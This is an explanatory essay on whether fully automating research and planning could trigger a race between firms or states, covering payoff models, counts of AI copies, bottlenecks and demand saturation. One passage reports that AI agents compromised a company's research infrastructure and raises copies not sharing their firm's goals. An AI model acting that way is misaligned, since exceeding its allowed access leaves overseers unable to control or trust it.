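# Why automated research and planning at very large scale could set off a race

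## What is full automation of research and planning, and what counts as a race for it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and searching for proofs. If they did all research and planning, a company or state that wanted more research would need more computers instead of more skilled people. Whoever first automated this work could run it at enormous scale, use much of it to build still better AI, and perhaps pull so far ahead that coming second would be worth little. Rivals who believe this have a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

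### Models, copies and compute

Developers first train an AI model and then run it. Training takes weeks or months, as thousands of chips adjust the model's billions of numbers until its outputs fit the examples and tasks the developers have chosen. The result is a file, which an operator loads onto chips to run the model and give it work. The same file can run in many places at once, and each running instance is called a copy. Adding a copy requires only chips and electricity, whereas each new human chemist needs as many years of schooling as the last.

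The number of copies an actor can run therefore depends on its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. A company whose AI reached their level, he says, could run thousands or millions of copies. He also thinks limited compute is the strongest objection to the idea that this would lead to runaway progress. The same chips have to run the copies, test their ideas and train the next model.

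No human staff could direct a million copies step by step, so work on this scale also needs AI agents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes agents as AI tools that can act on their own. An agent receives a goal, breaks it into steps, uses software to carry them out, checks the results and continues. Automated labour is work that AI systems do in this way and that would otherwise need a skilled person.

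### What the work covers, and how much of it a machine does

Research includes the natural sciences, engineering and the design of AI itself. AI design is especially important to the argument because its output is a better researcher. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a government project trying to win the race would probably automate this work first and then apply the result to other technologies.

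Planning means deciding what to do with the resources at hand, and in what order. Examples include company strategy, supply chain logistics and the conduct of military operations. Writers on AI competition say less about planning than about research, and usually include it in a wider notion such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in all or most tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Planning differs from research in that better planning is often valuable only because a rival's planning is worse. A new drug works whatever a competitor does, but a war plan works only if the enemy can't counter it.

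The degree of automation matters as much as the kind of work automated. CSET uses "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a tool that completes a line of code to a laboratory without staff. That definition is too broad for the argument about racing. An AI system may help a person who still does the job, or it may do most of the steps while people do the rest. A kind of work is fully automated when none of its steps needs a human.

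Automating every step of a project can speed it up much more than automating most steps. Suppose a project takes a hundred working days, and AI does ninety days' worth of the work in one day. The project now takes eleven days, which is about nine times faster. Adding more copies of the AI barely helps after that, because ten days of human work remain. If AI takes over those ten days as well, the speed is no longer limited by human work but by other things, such as compute or the time a physical experiment needs.

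A developer has reached full automation if the work could go on without people, even if it chooses to keep them in the process, for instance to approve each new experiment. Competition could do harm by pushing developers to drop these approvals, since each one takes time. Transformer argues that the advantage of automating first gives companies a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. Full automation may also come to different kinds of work at different times, for instance to software well before chemistry, so one actor could be first in one field and behind in another. The companies with the most advanced models already use AI to speed up their own research, but the experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate as a result or level off.

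### Race, prize and winner-take-most

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who sees no clear end point and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough. Jackson compares national competition to a pentathlon, in which endurance counts.

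A more modest definition avoids the difficulty about the finish line. A race is competition in which each side goes faster than it would choose to without rivals. Races are hard to observe under this definition because identifying one requires knowing how fast each side would have gone otherwise. A company that doubles its spending on chips may be reacting to a rival, or it may just have more customers.

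Wang's objection applies better to the prize, which is what an actor gains by coming first instead of second. If second place is nearly as good as first, the prize is small however valuable the technology. Roggeveen's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates how circumstances can change the prize even when the technology stays the same. In the Second World War, it mattered enormously who had the bomb first. In the Cold War, he writes, it is less clear that being second, third or fourth made as much difference.

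An outcome is winner-take-most when the first to succeed gets most of the total gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the contest for AGI as an extreme case, in which the winner gets a substantial prize and anyone who arrives later gets little. This is an assumption of the paper's model, and much of the disagreement about racing is over whether to accept it.

The popular version of the argument treats three claims as one: the total gain from full automation is large, whoever comes first gets most of it, and rivals therefore hurry. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing between states, allows that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

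A winner-take-most outcome does not guarantee that anyone hurries. An actor might judge that extra speed would hardly change its chance of winning, or that haste would risk a catastrophe worse than losing. Rivals can also rush without a winner-take-most outcome, either for a modest prize if rushing has little downside for them, or for a prize they wrongly believe exists.

### A race in numbers

Game theory makes these distinctions precise. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players.

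The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at RAND play it a hundred times in 1950. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker.

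Abraham and her co-authors apply the game to two identical countries that are developing AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below half. Acceleration by either country harms both equally, and this harm represents the added risk of catastrophe.

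To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the shared cost is 10. Suppose also that a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If both hold to the baseline, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 70 per cent of 100 plus 30 per cent of 20, minus 10, which is 66. The table gives one country's payoff in every case, first with these numbers and then with second place worth 60.

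| Choices | Payoff if second place is worth 20 | Payoff if second place is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 | 80 |
| It accelerates, the rival does not | 66 | 78 |
| The rival accelerates, it does not | 34 | 62 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 70 |

When second place is worth 20, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival shows restraint, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and end up with 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual acceleration is its only equilibrium.

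Raising the value of second place to 60 increases the total on offer from 120 to 160 but cuts the prize, which is the gap between first and second place, from 80 to 40. Accelerating while the rival holds back now yields 78, less than the 80 each country gets if both hold back, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets only 62. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each side needs confidence that the other will hold back. The incentive to hurry depends on the gap and not on the total, so it has weakened even though more wealth is at stake.

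The model simplifies by assuming that its two countries have the same information, agree about the risks and know that one of them will succeed. These assumptions may not hold for real competitors.

### Who could race

Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge that states, firms and researchers run several overlapping races, though their model assumes that governments steer the companies. A company that comes first could gain customers, investment and influence over technical standards, while a state may care more about military power and about not depending on a rival. The states usually paired in the literature are the United States and China, as in the volume of papers that Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces.

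A company that a government backs with money, energy, chips or protection from spies falls between a private competitor and a state. Such backing can turn a commercial race into a national one, even if nobody decided that it should. It also changes who could stop the race, because a government can set rules for two companies in its own country, but no authority can do the same for two great powers.

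### From Good to the present debate

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this idea before the technology existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good argued for building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it, not because somebody else might build it first.

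From the late 1970s, economists modelled patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts that work among the foundations of current models of AI competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combined this rivalry with the risk of disaster. In its model, teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. Enmity is therefore the size of the prize, meaning how much a team loses by coming second when the winner's AI works safely.

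A year later, in his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the largest imaginable prize a decisive strategic advantage, which is now its usual name. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The EA Forum (2020) entry on the term notes that this standard is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It is also far stricter than winner-take-most, because a company could collect most of the profits from automated research without any country being conquered. RAND's term decisive economic advantage, meaning an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals cannot restore the balance, is closer to that case.

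Paul Christiano raised early doubts about Bostrom's idea in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter on the subject. He accepted that a project whose AI improved abruptly would gain such an advantage, above all if nobody else saw the jump coming, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to this line of thought in a 2019 essay whose title states its thesis, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

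By 2025 the argument had moved into policy. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion into three camps, which differ over what the winner would get. The dominance doctrine holds that automated AI research would widen any small lead until nobody could catch up, and that the leader could then use that lead to gain military supremacy. The paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. According to the replacement doctrine, AI would take over much human work without upsetting the balance between powers, so the gains may be large, but coming first would not let one power dominate the others. The extinction doctrine holds that the builders would lose control of the AI, so nobody would benefit. The paper notes that many experts hedge between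 these positions.

The dispute in 2026 is partly about which game-theoretic model fits the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while the chance of losing control of the winning AI is low. When that chance is higher, each side would prefer to stop if it could be sure that the other would too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND urge the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course the technology takes. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could.

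## What does an actor gain from running automated workers at very large scale?

The gain from winning a race for automated labour depends on what a huge automated workforce could do that a large human staff can't. The first difference is how each workforce grows.

### Training once and running many times

An actor can run thousands of copies of an AI model, each exactly as good as the first, whereas the thousandth engineer a company hires is unlikely to be as good as the first. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, note that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each copy needs only a few dozen to run. Because every copy benefits from the same training, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on teaching one person.

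An actor can also turn money into automated workers faster than it can hire people. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, ending with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few employers could quadruple a staff of top researchers in a year, let alone two years in a row. Developers can't buy unlimited compute either, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

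Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the compute yields more than twice the output. An actor that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of its model. It can also train a better model, whose copies each get more done with the same chips. Human economies have increasing returns too, but weaker ones, because nobody can copy the best worker. Twice as many people produce twice as much, and some of them are researchers who find better methods for everyone.

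The size of the effect depends on the compute used to train the model, T, and the compute used to run it, I. The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that output is proportional to I, since twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. The second is that a developer can divide T by any factor x and keep output unchanged by multiplying I by x^c, where c is a constant. Developers already make such trades, for instance by letting a less thoroughly trained model reason for longer before it answers. Reducing T to 1 means dividing it by T, so running compute must rise to I × T^c to keep output unchanged. Output must therefore be proportional to I × T^c.

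Earlier work at Epoch AI put c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If a developer doubles the computation it spends on both training and running its model, output rises by a factor of 2 × 2^c, which is 4 when c is 1 and about 2.8 when c is 0.5. With c at 1, a rival with half the chips would have a quarter of the output if each side trained its own model. A rival that copied or stole the better model would be behind only in the number of copies it could run.

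The formula can't hold at every scale. In practice the trade-off works only over a few factors of ten, though Erdil and Besiroglu show that returns still increase under this limit if training and running compute grow together. The increasing returns eventually end because every task needs some minimum of computation, however good the model is. The argument also holds prices constant, although a large increase in output would lower the price of what the copies make.

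### Counting the copies

The number of copies an actor can run equals its total computing speed divided by the speed one copy needs. *Counting AGIs* describes Tom Davidson's calculation of this kind for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that OpenAI could run the model on the chips used to train it. Dividing the amount of computation used in training by the number of days it took gives the speed of those chips.

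A model produces text in tokens, which are pieces of words. Producing each one takes about two operations for every number in the model. Davidson estimated GPT-4's size from a rule of thumb that a model's best size grows with the square root of its training compute. He counted ten tokens a second as one worker.

The table repeats his calculation and applies it to a larger training run of 10^27 operations. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives that figure as a speculative estimate for Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model. The 100-day training time is an assumption.

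| Step | GPT-4 | A run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
| Length of training | 115 days | 100 days |
| Speed of the chips, per second | 3 × 10^18 operations | 1.2 × 10^20 operations |
| Cost of one token | 10^12 operations | 5.8 × 10^12 operations |
| Tokens per second | 3 million | 20 million |
| Copies at ten tokens a second | 300,000 | 2 million |

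The larger cluster is almost forty times faster, but each copy needs nearly six times as much compute, so the cluster can run less than seven times as many copies. Each copy should also do better work. These counts are probably somewhat high, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model.

A copy that writes at a human pace doesn't necessarily do a human's work, so Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares two ways of converting tokens into workers. It estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models in 2025, and that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. One of the conversions uses the speed of human thought. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's daily output would equal a day's thinking by 80 million people.

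The other conversion uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two conversions into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. But even the low end is far above the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts as staff of the leading AI companies.

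Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the number of copies could be much smaller if better performance comes from longer reasoning instead of better training. An earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), gives a rule of thumb that 100 times more compute per task improves a model about as much as 25 times more training compute. If each task needs 100 times more compute, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies at the same speed. The 2 million copies in the table would become 20,000, or there would still be 2 million, working at a hundredth of the speed.

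Ord adds that the first AI systems to match people might cost more than the people they could replace. Their owner would then have little reason to use them widely and no large profits to spend on more chips.

This burden may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a later estimate of 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At these rates, costs would fall a hundredfold in about two to three years. Real work may get cheaper more slowly than benchmarks suggest, since small models that imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on tests. And a lead of a few months, which Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive, might end before costs fell enough for the leader to run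 many copies.

### The fully automated firm

So far each copy has counted as a separate worker. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel argues that most people overlook what copies could do together. He is only 25 per cent sure his picture is roughly right.

Patel's firm could copy its best engineer a million times, including all the judgement and unwritten knowledge that make that engineer valuable. It could copy a whole team that works well and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could also copy its chief executive. Sundar Pichai can't personally oversee Google's 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of its middle managers, review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation according to one plan.

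In Patel's firm, a central model would also absorb what every copy learned and send out new copies that already knew it. A chief executive today, by contrast, depends on summaries that have passed through several layers of staff. Patel thinks a company like Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for this central model, because a single strategic insight could be worth billions. Once such a firm worked well in one industry, it could copy itself into another. This is hard for human firms because their habits and culture are tied to particular people.

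The economist Ronald Coase argued that a company does a job itself when that is cheaper than finding, bargaining with and checking an outside supplier. Patel infers from this that firms will grow much larger if AI makes internal coordination almost free. However, AI agents could also make it cheaper to find suppliers and check contracts, which would make it easier for small firms to work together. Coase's theory doesn't settle which effect would be stronger.

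Large organisations also suffer because employees pursue their own ends. Patel thinks an automated firm would escape this, but only if the copies reliably share the firm's goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a case in which that condition failed. In July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a training service after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Patel expects a worse version of this problem at the top of the firm, because the AI managers would know everything while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots, so no department would notice an error that all the others had made.

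A very large firm also needs a way to find out when its plans are wrong. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that planning inside a firm can be more efficient than a market in the short run but needs outside correction from profits and losses. He concludes that one firm would not inevitably take over the whole economy. Faster planning helps little when the missing information doesn't exist yet, such as whether customers will like a product. This problem is harder for a government ministry than for a company because a ministry has no profits to guide it, and an army may go decades without a real test of its war plans.

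AI planning could help much more with limited attention and slow communication than with poor feedback or weak control by owners. There is little direct evidence on this so far. OpenAI classified what its researchers' agents wrote between January and August 2026 and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. People continued to set the research priorities.

### Why the last human steps matter

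Patel's firm has no human workers, and much of its advantage depends on that. In the earlier example of a hundred-day project, the ten days of work left to people limited the speedup to about nine times. This follows from a general rule in computing called Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes almost instant and the rest takes as long as before, total speed rises by a factor of at most 1/(1−f). Automating half the work at most doubles the speed, automating 90 per cent allows up to a tenfold gain, and automating 99 per cent allows up to a hundredfold gain.

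The last few per cent of automation therefore matter most. A developer that goes from automating 90 per cent of the work to 99 per cent has automated only a tenth more, but it becomes ten times faster. A rival at 95 per cent would work at a fifth of its speed. Two actors with nearly equal AI could thus work at very different speeds, so the final step to full automation could bring a larger gain than any step before it.

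OpenAI's researchers had not reached that stage by the summer of 2026. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But when agents successfully completed a task that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once in over half of cases.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the output of a whole economy. They treat production as a chain of tasks that all need doing, so the scarcest task holds back the rest. How much it holds them back depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, extra output from one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from a single task would make total output unlimited.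 They use 0.3 as their main value for σ.

If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all spending, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5, this factor is 1/(1−s), which has the same form as the rule for speed.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP. GDP then rises by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5, and it more than triples if σ is 0.75. Economists can estimate σ only roughly, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

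These calculations assume that the amount of work on the remaining tasks stays the same. If everyone replaced by AI moved to those tasks, the same equations with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of almost 80 per cent instead of less than 20 per cent. That is an upper limit, because an accountant can't quickly become a surgeon, but it suggests that the smallest figures are too low for anything beyond the short run.

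Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computing as evidence that σ is below 1. A chip today has 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. As computing became abundant, its price fell faster than its use grew.

Even if weak links keep the economy's gain modest, that gain could still be enormous for one company in a race. A fifth of American GDP is several times the yearly sales of any company. However, a company that made such a gain might not be able to keep it. If automated work became as abundant as computing has, much of the income could go to whoever supplied the tasks that were still scarce.

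The model also predicts explosive growth if machines take over every task. If machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks, output still grows a great deal, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the dangers may arrive before the benefits. Large economic gains require AI to strengthen nearly every link in the chain, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, for instance by using an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system.

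### Working around the gap, and the next limit

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but people redesign work when one part of it becomes cheap. Jones and Tonetti allow for this with what they call new procedures. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors. Similarly, a laboratory that used to rely on an expert to choose the most promising of ten experiments might run all ten if AI made them cheap enough. It would then no longer need the expert's choice, even though no machine had learned to make it.

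Anthropic's figures on its own programming suggest that some rearrangement of this kind is already happening. The company reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated the effect on research output, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If their other work were a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. Kwa rules this out because they produced eight times as much. A standard economic formula in which coding and other work can partly replace each other gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times as much output per researcher.

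But the extra code may be worth less than the old code, because AI can use more lines to do the same job and people may ask it for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. If today's code is 1.83 times wordier, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. His central figure is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. In any case, the gain in research is much smaller than the gain in code.

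Even perfect automation of the human steps would leave other limits. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of AI research depends on the speed of labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, making labour 2.8 times faster speeds up research only about 1.8 times, and making it a hundred times faster speeds up research about thirteen times. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Outside AI research, the limit is often physical, because crops take a season to grow and drug trials have to wait for patients to recover.

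The gain from automating first would still depend on how many chips an actor had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third. If a small company reached full automation first, a slower rival with more chips could run many more copies of its automated workers as soon as it caught up.

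## How does this differ from competition over products whose demand saturates?

A huge automated workforce is worth having only while there is valuable work left for it to do. Makers of ordinary products eventually run out of customers who want more, and extra capacity then earns them little. Demand for labour may not run out in this way, because labour has so many uses. But even a practically unlimited market can have many suppliers, so the size of the demand doesn't determine how much of it one winner would get.

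### How demand for cloth, steel and cars ran out

Demand saturates when buyers have about as much of a product as they want, so even a large price cut increases sales only a little. The economist James Bessen (2019) traces this in three American industries in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Each grew quickly after an invention made its product cheaper. Textiles had the power loom, which American mills adopted in 1814, steel had the Bessemer process in 1856, and cars had Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913.

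At first, cheaper goods created jobs. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. Later, productivity grew faster than sales. American makers of woven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the decline, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

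He measures the change with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls 1 per cent.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. He attributes the fall to people having many uses for a product and valuing some more than others. Suppose a town has 100 uses for a roll of cloth, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and buys a roll for every use worth more than the price. At $80 it buys 20 rolls and spends $1,600. At $50 it buys 50 rolls and spends $2,500. At $20 it buys 80 rolls but again spends $1,600, and at $10 it spends $900. The first price cuts raise spending by bringing in many new uses, but the later ones mostly discount cloth that people would have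 bought anyway.

The same thing happens under several common assumptions about how value varies across uses. Bessen's model leaves out close substitutes and new products, either of which could change the pattern.

### From quantity to revenue

The history of jobs in these industries also shows how their revenue changed. In Bessen's model, labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to that cost, so an industry's revenue equals its wage bill. When productivity rises, revenue and the wage bill grow if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

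If the elasticity of demand is a constant e, the quantity sold is proportional to the price to the power −e, so the price at which buyers will take a quantity Q is proportional to Q^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to Q^(1−1/e).

Suppose output rises tenfold. If e is 2, the price must fall to about 32 per cent of its old level for buyers to take everything, and revenue rises to about 3.2 times what it was. If e is 1, the price must fall to a tenth, and revenue stays the same. If e is 0.5, the price must fall to a hundredth, and revenue drops to a tenth.

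A monopolist facing an elasticity of 0.5 would leave some of its capacity idle. Competing companies find this harder, because each can gain by selling a little more at the others' expense. In either case, companies have little reason to rush to build ten times the capacity, except to take customers from a rival.

### Why labour might not saturate

Cloth has a limited range of uses, whereas labour goes into making nearly everything. When people have enough cloth, the workers who made it can make something else. Bessen notes that people who predicted mass unemployment in the past reliably failed to foresee major new sources of demand. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) considers an extreme case in which the market for AI models would be the whole economy, because AI could do any cognitive task and, with suitable machinery, any physical task that people allowed it to do.

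Even if labour can do anything, each unit becomes less valuable as labour becomes more abundant, if everything else stays the same. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the labour elasticity of output in the United States at about 0.6, so 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.6 per cent more output. If this figure stayed constant, ten times as much labour would produce about four times as much output. Total pay would rise by the same proportion if workers were paid what an extra unit of labour adds to output, so labour as a whole would behave like a product with a price elasticity of demand of about 2.5.

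A constant 0.6 is probably too high, because it assumes that extra workers can make up for missing machines and buildings fairly easily. It requires an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 1, and Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. With 0.7, the same starting point and a fixed amount of capital, ten times as much labour would raise total pay to only 1.8 times its starting level. A hundred times as much labour would raise it to only 1.6 times that level, so demand for labour would have saturated much as demand for cloth did.

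Unlike cloth, automated labour can ease this problem by helping to make the things that are in short supply. Automated engineers could design power stations, chip factories and better AI. If labour, machinery and compute all grew tenfold together, output could grow tenfold as well. The limit would then be how fast people and machines can build things, and whether land or raw materials run short.

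The owner of automated labour also doesn't have to sell it. A mill can do little with unsold cloth, but a developer with spare copies of its AI can have them work on its next model, look for new drugs or plan a factory, and a government can use them for military planning. An owner who wants money still depends on markets, since copies that design drugs earn nothing until somebody buys the drugs. But the owner can keep moving its copies to whatever pays best, so it won't face saturated demand until good opportunities run out in every field at once.

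Computers are used in almost everything, including the design of better computers, yet the share of business income that goes to them is shrinking. This is a reason to doubt that demand for automated labour would keep growing without saturating. Labour that could do every task would be more versatile than any computer so far, but the first automated workers may be good at some kinds of work and useless at others. Demand for the work they can do might then saturate quite early.

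### Research or ordinary work

Arguments for a race usually stress automated research, but Epoch AI expects most of the value to come from automating ordinary jobs. It starts from official estimates that privately funded research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Adding public research brings this to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half of that growth came from more machinery and equipment per worker, and the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

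Epoch AI concludes that output responds about five times as strongly to labour in general as to R&D. Taken literally, this means doubling all labour would raise output by about 52 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for doubling R&D. The American economy also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research workers, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

A race depends more on who collects the gains from research than on their total size. Epoch AI argues that most of the gains go to customers, imitators and others outside the company that did the research. A company with the best automated researchers might therefore create enormous value and keep only a small part of it.

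The figures could understate research's contribution, partly because of those same benefits to others. Epoch AI considers this objection and points to influential work by Bloom and colleagues. Their estimates imply that output responds only half as strongly to R&D as to labour in general, even assuming that research causes all productivity growth.

The comparison also measures value to the whole economy, but some competitors want something else. A government that discovers how to defeat an enemy's submarines benefits because the enemy doesn't know how, even if the discovery adds nothing to national output. Research on AI itself could be worth more than other research if it led quickly to further improvements. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute would probably stop that process early, though it describes the evidence as poor.

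Epoch AI also expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. It listed fourteen of medical scientists' tasks and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Others involve handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. The order may well be different for software and AI research, which doesn't need a laboratory.

If most of the value lies in ordinary work, AI developers may have to share it with the businesses that do this work now. Korinek and Vipra point out that manufacturers and hospitals hold records useful for adapting a general model to their needs. A developer might have to pay for access to these records or leave part of the profit to its customers.

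### More software than people use

Software offers an early test of demand because AI has greatly increased the supply of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

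Programmers who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Most of the increase in code thus did not carry through to releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people still have to review changes and prepare releases.

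They then looked at finished programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply in Apple's store. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to attract even a modest audience.

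This looks like saturation, since people have limited time to spend on their phones. But Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra applications were simply bad or whether users need more time to find good ones. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. That omission is serious because an owner of automated programmers could use them to improve its own operations even if the public wanted no more applications.

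### Why unlimited demand can support many suppliers

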